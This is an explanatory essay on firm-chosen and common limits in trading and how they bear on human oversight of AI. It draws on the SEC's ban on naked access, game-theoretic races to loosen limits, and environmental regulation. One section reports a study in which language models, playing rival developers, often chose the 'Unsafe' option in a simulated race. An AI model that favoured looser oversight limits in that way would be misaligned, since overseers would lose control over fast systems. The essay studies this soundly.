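# Common Limits and Firm-Chosen Limits Under Competition: Trading Rules and the Oversight of AI

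## What firm-chosen limits and common limits are

In the oversight of automated systems, a limit is a bound that people set in advance on what a system, or the firm running it, may do without stopping or asking a person. For example, an automated stock-trading program tracks prices and sends orders within microseconds (millionths of a second) to an exchange, the marketplace that matches buyers with sellers. No person can approve each order at that speed, so someone at the firm decides beforehand that no order may exceed, say, 10,000 shares, and software rejects anything larger before it reaches the exchange.

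Competition makes it harder for a firm to keep tight limits. Such a firm turns away some orders and handles others a little more slowly, so a rival with looser limits may take its customers. Stock markets have addressed part of this problem with rules that bind every firm. AI companies may face similar pressure as their systems do more work with less supervision, and governments and the companies are arguing over whether similar rules could work for AI.

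### How a limit lets people oversee a fast system

Until the early 2000s, customers phoned in most orders and clerks wrote them down and passed them on, according to the Chicago Fed research letter *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012). At each step, someone who knew the current market price could question an order that looked like a mistake. A person who approves each action sees it in context and can refuse it for a reason that nobody thought to put in a written rule. But approval takes at least a few seconds. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) identified 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in stock prices between 2006 and 2011. The crashes lasted less than 650 milliseconds and the spikes less than 950, which is at the edge of what a person can notice and respond to.

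Reviewing orders after they are placed does not slow them down, but the damage may already be done. The SEC (2010), the US securities regulator, gave the example of a faulty program that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the staff need two minutes to notice, the program will have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

A limit is a human judgement made before the orders it applies to. Somebody considers how large the firm's normal orders are and how big a loss it could absorb, then picks a number, and a computer applies it to every order that follows. The Chicago Fed's *Controlling risk in a lightning-speed trading environment* points out that trading programs run with little or no human intervention, yet people decide how to build and test them, when to switch them on and off, and who may use them. Setting a limit is another such decision. It provides weaker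 oversight than approving each order, since the person has judged a whole class of orders and may never see the one that causes harm.

A limit therefore catches only the errors it was designed to catch. Each order in the SEC's example is worth $6,000, so a cap on order size would let all 120,000 of them through. A $1 million cap on the total value of a customer's orders, counting every order in full, would reject the 167th order, about a sixth of a second after the fault began. The SEC's release also describes a typing mistake in which someone means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 and enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders come to $4,000, so neither cap would catch the mistake. Catching it would require comparing the order's price with the stock's current price.

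For this reason, firms run several automatic tests, called pre-trade checks, on an order's size, price and credit before it reaches an exchange. The kill switch is a backup that immediately stops all of a firm's or a customer's trading. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a futures industry trade association's guide, describes the kill switch as a last resort that depends on a person's judgement in the moment, and suggests that good pre-trade checks at every level may make it redundant.

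### What an automatic check costs

Pre-trade checks are automated, but they still take time because the computer must compare each order with the limit before passing it on. In a filing that the SEC (2023) published, the exchange NYSE National expected all of its checks together to add well under one microsecond. Small delays can matter when firms race to trade on the same price change. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, examined nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015 and found that the winner of such a race most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds. An order may also pass separate checks at the trading firm, the broker and the exchange, each of which adds to the delay.

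The other cost is refused business, which probably matters more for firms that do not race. A cap of 10,000 shares stops a mistaken order for a million, but it also stops a pension fund that wants to sell 20,000. The fund must then split its order, ask for an exception or go elsewhere. When the SEC proposed that brokers filter out duplicate orders, one commenter worried about customers whose orders only looked like duplicates. No setting avoids both kinds of error, because tightening a limit to stop more bad orders also stops more good ones.

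The same trade-off arises with an AI agent, an AI system that plans and carries out a task in many steps, such as writing and testing software. The business using it might require the agent to ask before spending more than $100 or deleting a file. Each time it asks, the agent has to wait for a person to answer, which here takes minutes or hours. A customer in a hurry might well prefer an agent that asks less often.

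### Who sets a limit and whom it binds

A broker is a firm that passes its customers' orders to an exchange, and in the US it is legally responsible for all trading under its own identifier. According to FIA's guide, a trader may cap the size of its orders to stay within its own risk tolerance, its broker may set another cap after reviewing the trader, and the exchange may set a third to keep out orders too large for the market to absorb. The three caps can be identical in form, but they differ in who can change them and who has to obey them.

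A firm-chosen limit is one that a single firm sets for itself and can change on its own. For example, a broker that caps a customer's orders at 50,000 shares on Monday can raise the cap to 100,000 on Tuesday without any rival's consent. The safety policies that AI companies publish are largely firm-chosen limits. The most important companies here are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models. A California Assembly analysis of SB 53, the state's 2025 AI law, identifies them by the extraordinary amount of computing power they use.

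Several firms can also agree voluntarily to keep similar limits, with each free to leave the agreement. Industry standards work in much the same way. For example, FIA recommends that trading systems refuse any order in a product for which nobody has set a size limit, but the recommendation has no legal force of its own. An agreement or a standard adds to a firm-chosen limit by letting each firm know what the others have said they will do, and a firm that believes them may find it easier to be cautious.

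A common limit binds every competitor in a market, usually through law or the market's own rules. A firm cannot drop it and keep competing there.

Whether a limit is common depends on which competitors are being compared. An exchange's maximum order size is a common limit for the brokers that trade there, because none of them can offer customers a larger order on that exchange. Among exchanges, it is a firm-chosen limit, because each exchange sets its own maximum and another may choose a higher one. Aquilina and colleagues counted 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues trading the same US stocks. The useful quantity is coverage, the share of the relevant competitors that a limit binds.

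Some arrangements mix the two. NYSE National sends every order through its checks, including orders from firms that have set no limits there, so a firm gains no speed by leaving its limits blank. The delay is common to all firms, but each firm chooses its own limits. This removes one reason to avoid limits, the lost time, but firms that set them can still have orders refused. Hyannis Port Research's *Comment Letter and Petition for Suspension and Disapproval* (2023) objected to the design. The company sells pre-trade checks, and complained that its customers would now wait for two sets of checks while firms using only the exchange's checks waited for one, which it called a "latency tax". It has a commercial interest, but it is right that the same delay is a larger burden on a firm that already runs its checks somewhere else.

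### Three degrees of sameness

Rules that bind everyone can still leave firms a great deal of freedom. It helps to separate three degrees of sameness:

- Under a common duty, every firm must have some limit, and each picks its own value. Since 2011 the SEC has required every broker with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed the broker's own size, price and credit limits.
- Under a common number, every firm must use the same value. US price bands, which FINRA's *Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan* describes, keep trades in a stock within one range across the whole market.
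- Under a common trigger, one signal stops everybody at the same time. The US market-wide circuit breaker halts all stock trading when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls by a set percentage in a day.

The SEC deliberately wrote its common duty in general terms. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker must reject orders that exceed "appropriate price or size parameters", and the broker works out what is appropriate. The SEC rejected a single standard for all because a broker that serves ordinary households may need quite different controls from one that serves high-speed traders. As a result, two brokers may both comply with limits that are far apart, and a customer who dislikes the tighter limit can move to the broker with the looser one. The common duty requires every broker to have a limit but still lets brokers compete over where to set it.

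A common number removes that leeway but fits some products worse. FIA advises different maximum order sizes for different products, and a number that suits a heavily traded stock could be absurd for one that trades a few times a day. Whoever sets a common number must either accept some bad fits or write a formula that adjusts to the circumstances, which would give firms more to argue about.

A common trigger always contains a common number, such as the percentage fall that sets off a circuit breaker. Unlike a common number alone, it makes every firm stop, including those that have done nothing unusual. A broker that sends only small orders is unaffected by a shared maximum order size, but it must stop with everyone else when a circuit breaker trips. This is useful where one firm stopping alone would achieve little because the others would carry on.

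AI already has an example of the loosest degree, a common duty. California's SB 53 requires developers of advanced AI to publish the frameworks they use to govern their models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, *California's SB 53*. A common number would be a much tighter limit. It might be a fixed level of some measured ability above which no developer could release a model without the same safeguards. A signal that made all developers pause together would be tighter still.

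### The argument in four premises

The case for using common limits to protect human oversight of AI rests on four premises:

1. Looser limits win business. A firm whose limits are tighter than its rivals' loses customers or trades to them, a loss one can call the disadvantage of caution.
2. Firms respond by loosening. Each relaxes its limits because it fears losing business to the others, and the result is a race to loosen.
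3. A rule that binds every competitor removes the penalty for caution, because no rival can then offer anything looser.
4. People can write and enforce such a rule for AI.

Any one of these can be false while the other three are true.

A firm that sets its own limit does not lose business if its customers want the limit or don't mind it. A broker that caps orders at 10,000 shares loses almost nothing if its customers never order more than 500, and a hospital might pay extra for an AI system that asks for approval before acting.

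A firm that loses some business to looser rivals may still keep its limits. Its owners might judge that a runaway program would cost them more than the lost customers do, depending on how much of the harm would fall on them. The harm that falls on others is the spillover, and the larger it is, the weaker the firm's own reasons to keep its limits.

Whether the third premise holds depends largely on which firms the rule covers and how similar it makes their limits. If it leaves out important rivals, such as those in another country, the firms it covers are still at a disadvantage when they are cautious. If the rule creates a common duty without a common number, firms can still compete over the numbers. A common number might shift competition to another kind of limit that the rule does not address.

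The fourth claim is about AI in particular, and a good record in trading would not establish it. A trading order has a size and a price, and it must pass through a broker or an exchange, where a computer can check it. An AI agent might draft a contract, change a database and send an email within one task. These actions share no unit of size and need not pass through any single checkpoint, so anyone writing a common limit for such agents would have to decide what to count and where to count it.

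## Why caution can cost a firm business

Ice hockey offers a well-known parallel to the premise that looser limits win business. The economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) begins with a *Newsweek* report on why players still skated without helmets after a hockey stick had injured the brain of Boston's Teddy Green. One star blamed vanity, and many players believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player admitted that going without a helmet was foolish, but said he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He said that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. Don Awrey, shaken by the sight of Green, announced that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anyone said, but Schelling noted that he still played without one.

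Another economist, Robert Frank, retold the story in a column printed in the Taipei Times (2005). In his version, players choose not to wear helmets when left to themselves but almost always favour a helmet rule in a secret ballot, though he cites no particular vote. A player without a helmet may see and hear slightly better, which makes his team a little more likely to win. When the opponents take theirs off too, the advantage disappears and everyone is more likely to be injured. Frank traces the problem to rewards that depend on relative performance, because a team wins by playing better than the other team. He sees the same pattern when workers take dangerous jobs for higher pay and spend the money on houses near good schools. If many families do this, house prices rise, and half of all children still attend schools in the bottom half.

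Firms that compete for a fixed amount of business are in a similar position. A broker that drops a check that takes a microsecond becomes faster than its rivals and may win orders from them, but the advantage disappears if they all drop it. Frank also warns against inferring what people want from what they do under such pressure. A player who goes without a helmet may sincerely want a helmet rule, as a firm that loosens its limits may want a common limit.

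### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms share a market and each earns 10 with tight limits. If one loosens its limits alone, it wins customers and gains 4, while its rival loses 6. (The gain might be smaller than the loss because the firm had to offer a discount to win the customers.) If both loosen, customers have no reason to move, so neither firm gains or loses business. Loose limits also cause accidents, which cost the loose firm c and the other firm a spillover of 3. For instance, one firm's faulty program might set off a price crash in which the other loses money.

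A firm that loosens alone therefore earns 10 + 4 − c, or 14 − c. Its tight rival earns 10 − 6 − 3, or 1. If both loosen, each earns 10 − c − 3, or 7 − c.

| Cost of accidents to the loose firm | Both tight | One loose, one tight | Both loose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 2 | 10 each | 12 for the loose firm, 1 for the tight firm | 5 each | Both loosen |
| c = 5 | 10 each | 9 for the loose firm, 1 for the tight firm | 2 each | Each does what it expects the other to do |
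| c = 7 | 10 each | 7 for the loose firm, 1 for the tight firm | 0 each | Both stay tight |

A firm deciding whether to loosen has to consider what its rival might do. If the rival is tight, loosening changes the firm's earnings from 10 to 14 − c, so the firm gains if c is below 4, the business it would win by loosening. If the rival is loose, loosening changes the firm's earnings from 1 to 7 − c, so the firm gains if c is below 6, the business it would lose by staying tight.

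When c is below 4, a firm earns more by loosening its limits, whether its rival's are tight or loose. With c at 2, loosening earns it 12 instead of 10 if its rival stays tight, and 5 instead of 1 if its rival loosens. Both firms therefore loosen and earn 5 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had stayed tight. Game theorists call this kind of race to loosen a prisoner's dilemma.

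When c is between 4 and 6, neither firm wants to loosen first. With c at 5, a firm that loosens alone gets 9 instead of the 10 it would get by staying tight. But if it expects its rival to loosen, it will loosen too, because it then gets 2 instead of 1. This is an assurance game, in which each firm prefers to be cautious if it trusts the other to be cautious. Both firms may stay tight for years, or both may stay loose even though they would do better if both were tight.

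When c is above 6, there is no race. A tight firm beside a loose one still loses customers and earns only 1, but it stays tight because loosening its limits would cost it more in accidents than those customers are worth.

The spillover lowers the firms' earnings without changing their choices. A firm loses 3 whenever its rival is loose, whether or not it loosens too, so the loss cancels out when the firm compares its two options. If the spillover were 30, a tight firm beside a loose rival would earn −26 and a loose one would earn −20 − c. The difference would still be 6 − c, and the thresholds would still be 4 and 6.

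How much the firms want a common limit depends partly on who bears the spillover. In the game it falls on the rival, so a rule that keeps both firms tight spares each of them 3 as well as c. If it fell on the public instead, and c were only 0.5, both firms would still loosen, but each would earn 9.5. A rule would then be worth only 0.5 to each firm, though it would spare the public harm worth 6. Firms whose accidents mostly hurt other people therefore have less reason to ask for a rule than hockey players, who would vote for helmets because the injuries are their own.

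The assurance game arises only because losing customers costs a firm more than winning them earns it. If the numbers are reversed, so that a firm gains 6 by loosening alone and its rival loses 4, and c is 5, the loose firm earns 11 and the tight firm earns 3. The tight firm would earn only 2 if it loosened too, so the race stops with one firm loose and the other cautious and smaller.

With more than two competitors, the number that hold back matters. Schelling looks for the smallest group whose members would be better off if they all showed restraint than if nobody did, even if everyone outside the group carried on. In his whaling example, if enough ships hunt without restraint, the restrained whalers cannot be better off, however many there are. In the two-firm game at c = 2, the smallest such group is both firms, and a rule that bound only one would cut that firm's earnings from 5 to 1.

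### What rules, information and liability can do

Schelling distinguishes problems where a better outcome lasts once everyone expects it from problems where that outcome requires coercion or an enforceable contract. The game can be either kind of problem, depending on c, so the right remedy also depends on c.

A mandate that both firms stay tight is most needed when c is 2, because each firm would otherwise loosen, no matter what it expected its rival to do. The mandate raises each firm's earnings from 5 to 10, but it needs enforcing, since a firm that breaks it alone earns 12. The expected penalty has to exceed 2, so if inspectors catch half of all breaches, the fine has to exceed 4. When c is 5, a mandate can raise the earnings of two loose firms from 2 to 10 each, and afterwards neither has a reason to break it. When c is 7, both firms would stay tight without a mandate, so it adds only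 the cost of proving that they comply.

Credible information about rivals, such as an outside inspector's report on each firm's limits, can be enough when c is 5. If a firm thinks its rival is tight with probability p, it expects to earn 1 + 9p by staying tight and 2 + 7p by loosening, so it stays tight when p is above one half. The required probability depends on how tempting the rival's customers are. It rises to three quarters at c = 4.5 and falls to one quarter at c = 5.5.

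The same information doesn't help in a single round at c = 2, because learning that the rival is tight only confirms that loosening would earn 12. It can help if the firms compete month after month, because each can warn that it will loosen if the other does. A firm that loosens first then gains 2 for one month and loses 5 in every later month. The threat works only if each firm quickly finds out what the other has done.

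Liability makes a firm pay for the harm it does to others. If a loose firm must compensate its rival for the whole spillover, loosening costs it c + 3, and the thresholds fall from 4 and 6 to 1 and 3. At c = 5 this ends the race. At c = 2 it turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If its rival is tight, a firm now earns 9 by loosening and 10 by staying tight, but if its rival is loose, it still earns 5 by loosening and only 4 by staying tight. The firms would then need both liability and information. If c is below 1, both firms loosen even under full liability, because courts award damages for accidents but not for lost customers.

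Liability also weakens quickly when it is incomplete. A court may not be able to trace an accident to one firm, or the firm may go bankrupt before it pays. If a firm expects to pay only half of the spillover, loosening at c = 2 costs it 3.5, which is below 4, so the original race returns.

This assumes that the firms know c. In practice, c is mostly the expected cost of rare accidents, and firms can honestly disagree about it. Suppose one firm believes c is 3 and loosens its limits, while the other believes c is 5. The second firm would have kept its limits tight if its rival had done the same, but now it loosens them too, because a payoff of 2 is better than 1. One optimistic firm can therefore start a race even if the other would have preferred to stay cautious.

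### What the game leaves out

In the game, customers gain nothing when both firms loosen their limits, but real customers might gain a lot. A pension fund that wants to sell 20,000 shares is better off with a broker that accepts the order, and some fast traders valued speed enough to seek "naked access", a connection to an exchange without a broker's checks. At c = 2, a common tight limit raises the two firms' combined earnings by 10. If customers lose more than 10 in total from slower service and refused orders, the limit does more harm than good.

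Firms may support a common limit because it spares them from competing. Schelling notes that people who escape a prisoner's dilemma can be conspirators organising a monopoly, in which case outsiders would prefer them not to escape. A firm's support for a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule is good for anyone else.

Competition might also reward caution directly, in a "race to the top", because customers may trust a careful firm more and good engineers may prefer to work there. In the game, a reward for staying tight has the same effect as a higher c. At c = 2, a reward above 2 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and a reward above 4 would end the race to loosen limits.

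Adler (2013) argues that competition among US states for residents and employers can produce better policy, provided that states cannot push the costs of their choices onto others. This condition is just as important for firms. A hospital might pay more for an AI system that asks before changing a patient's record, because a mistake would harm the hospital. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop other customers from misusing the same system. So a race to the top could improve the limits that protect a firm's own customers without reducing harm to others. Customers also have to be able to tell which firms have stricter limits, which is hard before an accident has happened.

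Caution can also hurt a firm's reputation. Schelling observes that a player who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, while nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Similarly, a trading firm might look slow or nervous if it were the only one asking customers to confirm large orders. A common limit would remove both the stigma and the competitive disadvantage.

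A broader objection comes from environmental law, where many people have argued that states compete for factories by relaxing pollution rules, so the federal government must set minimum standards. In *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, Revesz (1997) restated a critique of this reasoning that he first published in 1992. He begins by describing states as sellers of the right to locate within their borders. Competition between sellers is usually good for society, so anyone who thinks it harmful in this market ought to explain why.

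He then turns to a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which states compete for investment by choosing a tax rate and a pollution standard. Investment can move freely between states, workers cannot, and pollution stays in the state that produces it. A laxer standard attracts investment, which raises wages, but the added pollution harms the same people who earn those wages. Each state therefore relaxes its standard until a little more pollution would harm residents as much as it adds to their pay. That standard is also best for the country as a whole, so competition does not cause a race to the bottom.

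The model and the two-firm game lead to opposite conclusions because they differ in who gains and who is harmed. In the model, each state bears all the harm from its own laxity, and the investment it attracts makes its residents richer. In the game, some of the harm falls on the other firm, and customers gain nothing. Without the spillover, at c = 2, the two firms still lose 4 between them by loosening, but there is a net gain overall if their customers gain more than 4. Whether a real market is closer to the model or to the game depends on how large the spillover is and how much customers value what looser limits allow.

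Revesz accepts that states might sometimes set standards that are too lax, but argues that they might equally set standards that are too strict. A state that subsidises new factories, for example, loses money on each one and may tighten its pollution rules to keep the number down. Competition alone therefore doesn't justify minimum standards everywhere.

Revesz's last argument, in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* (1997), is that a common standard may only move the competition to another area. In his example, one state has weak pollution rules and strict worker-safety rules, another has the reverse, and employers have no reason to move. A federal law then imposes strict pollution rules on both. The first state is now the more expensive place to do business, so it weakens its worker-safety rules to keep its employers. By the same logic, brokers that must all use one maximum order size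 might compete by offering customers more credit. This is a serious problem for anyone designing a common limit, but the limit still helps if firms end up competing over something less dangerous.

Revesz makes an exception for spillovers: where pollution crosses a border and the states cannot easily bargain over it, he finds the case for federal rules compelling, so long as the rules target the pollution that crosses. US air-quality law long failed to do this. Its standards applied largely to the air within each state's own borders, so states could meet them by encouraging tall chimneys that sent the smoke to their neighbours. The country had two chimneys over 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985.

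Researchers disagree about whether states race at all. Engel surveyed state environmental regulators and concluded that they do. The theory predicts that states will follow laxer rivals more readily than stricter ones. David Konisky's study of enforcement between 1985 and 2000, summarised by Good Authority, found that states reacted to one another but not in this lopsided way. *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, a later study by Konisky and Woods, examined 35 years of state enforcement of mining and air-pollution rules and found robust evidence of the lopsided pattern. The longer record makes it hard to dismiss the race as merely theoretical, but it does not settle whether the result is bad, which is why Swire distinguishes a race to laxity from a race to undesirable results.

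### Two experiments with an idealised AI race

An experiment with payoffs fixed in advance can test the second premise, that competitors respond to pressure by loosening their limits. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people played rival companies developing a technology. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed it.

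In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

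Choosing Unsafe also carried a risk, but only for the winner of the race, who could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Under these rules, two players who always choose Unsafe do worse than two who always choose Safe only in the groups with the 60% and 90% caps. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 each with the 10% cap, 27 with the 60% cap and 7 with the 90% cap. Even with the 90% cap, players have a strong incentive to get slightly ahead. A player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize, with a 10% risk of losing it, and can expect about 99 points.

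Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time with the 10% cap and 56% of the time with each of the 60% and 90% caps. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, differed significantly from the others. Before collecting any data, the researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. A player's willingness to take risks, measured by a separate choice between gambles, also did not predict how often that player chose Unsafe. The cap is the nearest thing in this experiment to c, the private cost of accidents, and raising it from 10% to 60% reduced unsafe choices by only eight percentage points.

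The rival's previous choice was a better predictor of what a player would do. In one of the simpler statistical models, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the round before. This looks more like the assurance game, in which firms match each other, than the prisoner's dilemma, in which they loosen their limits whatever their rivals do. If companies behave in the same way, credible information about rivals might partly substitute for a mandate.

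The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, has weaker support. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, so players who were behind took more risks. But this result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the model leaves out the player's first-round choice. After a round in which the player chose Unsafe, the estimate is reversed, with players who were ahead taking slightly more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han found both the copying and the falling-behind patterns in exploratory analyses, after their original predictions had failed, and they caution against interpreting either as cause and effect.

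In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues repeated the race in *Humans Are More Diverse*, using language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as the players. Safe again advanced a player 1.0 step and Unsafe 1.5. The models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time.

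GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did next, was almost useless for predicting what GPT-5.4-nano did. Models chose Unsafe between 50 and 98 percentage points more often when the researchers told them to play an executive who was very willing to take risks than when they told them to play a very cautious one.

It is also unclear how well such players understand the race. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model not among the seven above. It stated the rules correctly 97% of the time, but gave the correct state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the correct expected payoff only 17% of the time. The rate of unsafe behaviour in a simulated AI race can evidently be high or low depending on which model plays and how the researcher describes its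 role, so the simulation is a poor basis for predicting what companies will do.

The human experiment is better evidence about people, but its players were individuals competing for £2, while a company has a board, employees who may object and customers who read about its accidents. The players also knew exactly how much each choice would pay and how far it would raise their risk, which a company has to guess. Neither study could show that looser limits win business, because the researchers wrote that advantage into the rules. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so nobody had to consider harm to others. Every player also faced a rival, so the studies can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition. Neither study tested a common limit, which would require another group in which a rule restricted how often both players could choose Unsafe.

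## Trading limits set by one broker or one exchange

Before 2011, brokers in the US stock market could choose whether to check a customer's orders, so trading from that period can be used to test whether customers favour looser limits.

### Brokers that checked nothing

Only brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, so any other firm that wants to trade there must use a broker's identifier. The customer's orders usually pass through the broker's computers on their way to the exchange, but under sponsored access the customer sends them straight to the exchange under the broker's name. Some brokers had an outside technology company check these orders on the way. Others applied no checks, a practice known as naked access, and some accepted the customer's assurance that it had its own controls. The broker was still legally responsible for orders it might never have seen.

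Customers wanted naked access mainly for speed. The SEC also mentions lower commissions and exchange fees, and the ability to keep trading strategies secret from the broker. In the November 2010 release that banned the practice, the SEC cited an estimate that it accounted for 38% of daily US share trading volume.

The SEC's example of a faulty program that enters $720 million of orders in two minutes shows what could go wrong when nobody checks the orders. The release also describes a real case from 30 September 2008, when one firm's erroneous orders flooded an exchange late in the day and Google's share price fell by 93% at one point. Many trades had to be cancelled. The SEC does not say that those orders came through naked access, but they show how one firm's mistake can affect everyone trading the same stock.

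Some of the best evidence that brokers lose business when they check orders comes from the futures industry. A working group of exchanges, trading firms and clearing firms (brokers that guarantee their customers' trades) produced FIA's *Market Access Risk Management Recommendations* (2010). The group reported that pre-trade checks had "become a point of negotiation" between trading firms and clearing firms because the checks could delay a trade. It wanted exchanges to run the basic checks and delay every order equally, so that a clearing firm could set careful limits "without fear that it will lose business" to less careful ones. The next year, an advisory committee of the CFTC (2011), the US futures regulator, heard a similar principle, that rules should not advantage a firm "that acts less responsibly".

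FIA's group did not count any lost customers, and clearing firms stood to gain if exchanges built the checks for them. But its account is more believable than a complaint from brokers alone, because the group also included trading firms such as GETCO and DRW, which were on the other side of those negotiations.

### Did cautious brokers give in?

The evidence that brokers loosened their limits in response is weaker. The SEC said that some brokers had refused to offer naked access because of its risks, and that without a rule they "could be compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to offer it. This was a forecast, and the SEC did not name any broker that had already yielded to those pressures.

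Most brokers probably kept checking their customers' orders. The SEC expected its rule to cover 1,375 brokers and believed that most of them already complied or nearly did. People in the industry told its staff that very few small brokers, if any, gave customers unchecked access. So a minority of brokers seems to have handled a large share of the market's volume without checks.

This resembles the version of the two-firm game in which one firm loosens its limits and the other stays cautious and smaller. A broker whose customers were mostly pension funds would have gained little from naked access, since those customers didn't compete on speed. Alternatively, a race to loosen limits may have begun before the SEC interrupted it. The SEC proposed the ban in January 2010, and after that a broker had little reason to start a business that might soon be illegal. The 38% figure covers only one point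 in time, so we can't use it to determine which account is right.

Events after the ban give some further support to the premise that looser limits win business. Craig (2016), in *Checking the Unchecked*, recalled that fast traders had favoured the few large brokers that offered naked access, and that the ban let smaller brokers compete for their orders. If so, customers had been choosing brokers partly for the lack of checks. Craig worked for Fidessa, which sold trading software to those smaller brokers, and he gave no figures.

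Several firms had told the SEC to expect the opposite. They argued that small brokers depended on sponsored access through larger ones, which gave them a fast connection and let them pool orders to get lower exchange fees. The SEC accepted that its rule might lead some small brokers to merge. Both accounts could be true of different firms, since a small broker that rented a fast connection would lose it, while one that had refused to offer naked access could gain customers.

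### What the SEC's rule required

The ban is part of Rule 15c3-5, often called the Market Access Rule. Every order must pass automatic checks before it reaches an exchange, and the broker must control the financial checks itself. The broker must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading, and it must block orders that look like mistakes. It must review the system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the system complies.

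As first proposed, the SEC's rule would not have covered orders that investment funds and other non-broker customers sent directly to a private trading venue. No commenter defended this gap, and the final rule requires the venue's operator to check those orders. The rule also covers a broker's trading for itself. Some firms thought this unnecessary, while another warned that leaving it out would favour the broker's own traders over its customers.

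The rule is strict in some respects. A broker has to count orders when a customer enters them, whether or not they trade. If a broker divides a customer's total credit limit of $1 million equally among five exchanges, the customer can have up to $200,000 of orders on each. The broker cannot raise the limit on one exchange just because the customer has used nothing on the other four.

However, the broker chooses the $1 million figure. It may also count an order at less than its full value if, under a reasonable model, the order is unlikely to trade. The rule therefore gives all brokers the same duty to check orders but lets each choose its own numbers. Brokers can still compete by setting looser limits, though no longer by skipping the checks altogether.

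Brokers were not entirely happy with this freedom. Craig recalls them asking what level was appropriate for each check, and whether they could adjust a limit when a big client brought a massive order. The rule requires brokers to keep a written description of their controls, but it doesn't require them to publish it. A cautious broker therefore can't easily find out whether its rivals are cautious too, and firms in an assurance game need to know that.

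### The objection about delay

Many objections to the rule concerned speed and cost. Some commenters told the SEC that the checks would slow orders and leave fewer buyers and sellers in the market, and one said they would make some small firms' trading programs useless. The SEC largely conceded these points. It expected longer delays and higher trading costs, and accepted that some small firms might have to cut back their automated trading. But it judged that the protection outweighed these drawbacks, and pointed out that the ban applied to all brokers, not just small ones.

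The SEC estimated that the industry would spend about $114 million initially, or roughly $83,000 per broker, and nearly as much each year after that. Some commenters put the cost for a single firm at $1 million a year or more. The SEC replied that such firms would be rare, because most brokers already had suitable systems.

Sellers soon competed to reduce the delay. Shortly before the main deadline in July 2011, A-Team Insight's *Delaying The Inevitable* reported that large banks, including Deutsche Bank and Morgan Stanley, claimed their checks added only two or three microseconds. Fixnetix, a technology company, advertised a system that ran more than 20 checks in under 100 nanoseconds, or a tenth of a microsecond.

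These are sellers' claims. The winner of a trading race in London most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds. A delay of 3 microseconds would use up a good part of that lead, while a tenth of a microsecond would use up almost none of it. If Fixnetix's claim was accurate, a trader using its system would have gained little speed by skipping the checks.

The rule probably helped bring this about. While naked access was legal, a trader who found the checks too slow could skip them. Once every order had to be checked, every fast trader became a possible customer for a faster check. A common duty can therefore reduce the burden of caution as well as share it equally, at least where engineers can make the check faster without weakening it.

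### Checks that firms still skipped

Firms can also save time by running fewer checks. In 2012, more than a year after the rule took effect, the Chicago Fed published Carol Clark's findings from interviews with more than 30 technology vendors, brokers, trading firms, exchanges and clearinghouses. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer pre-trade checks to some strategies than to others, and said they did so to reduce delay.

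These were the trading firms' own checks, which an order goes through before it reaches the broker's or the exchange's checks. The SEC's rule applies to brokers, so a trading firm that was not a broker could drop its own checks without breaking the rule. Pressure for speed continued to weaken the limits that firms were free to choose.

It is less clear whether brokers did the same. Some advertised how quickly they could check an order, and Clark warned that some might weaken their checks to become faster, but she did not report that any had. Other brokers relied entirely on the exchange's checks, which might not stop every mistaken order. An order can pass through several layers of checks and still be poorly checked if each firm relies on the next.

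Runaway programs were more common than Clark and her colleagues had expected. Two of the four clearing brokers, two-thirds of the firms trading for themselves and every exchange in the study had experienced at least one. One trading firm had two incidents, the second caused by a bug introduced while fixing the first. The study can't show whether the SEC's rule reduced such accidents, because it makes no comparison with the years before the rule and also covers futures brokers, for which the CFTC adopted separate rules only in April 2012.

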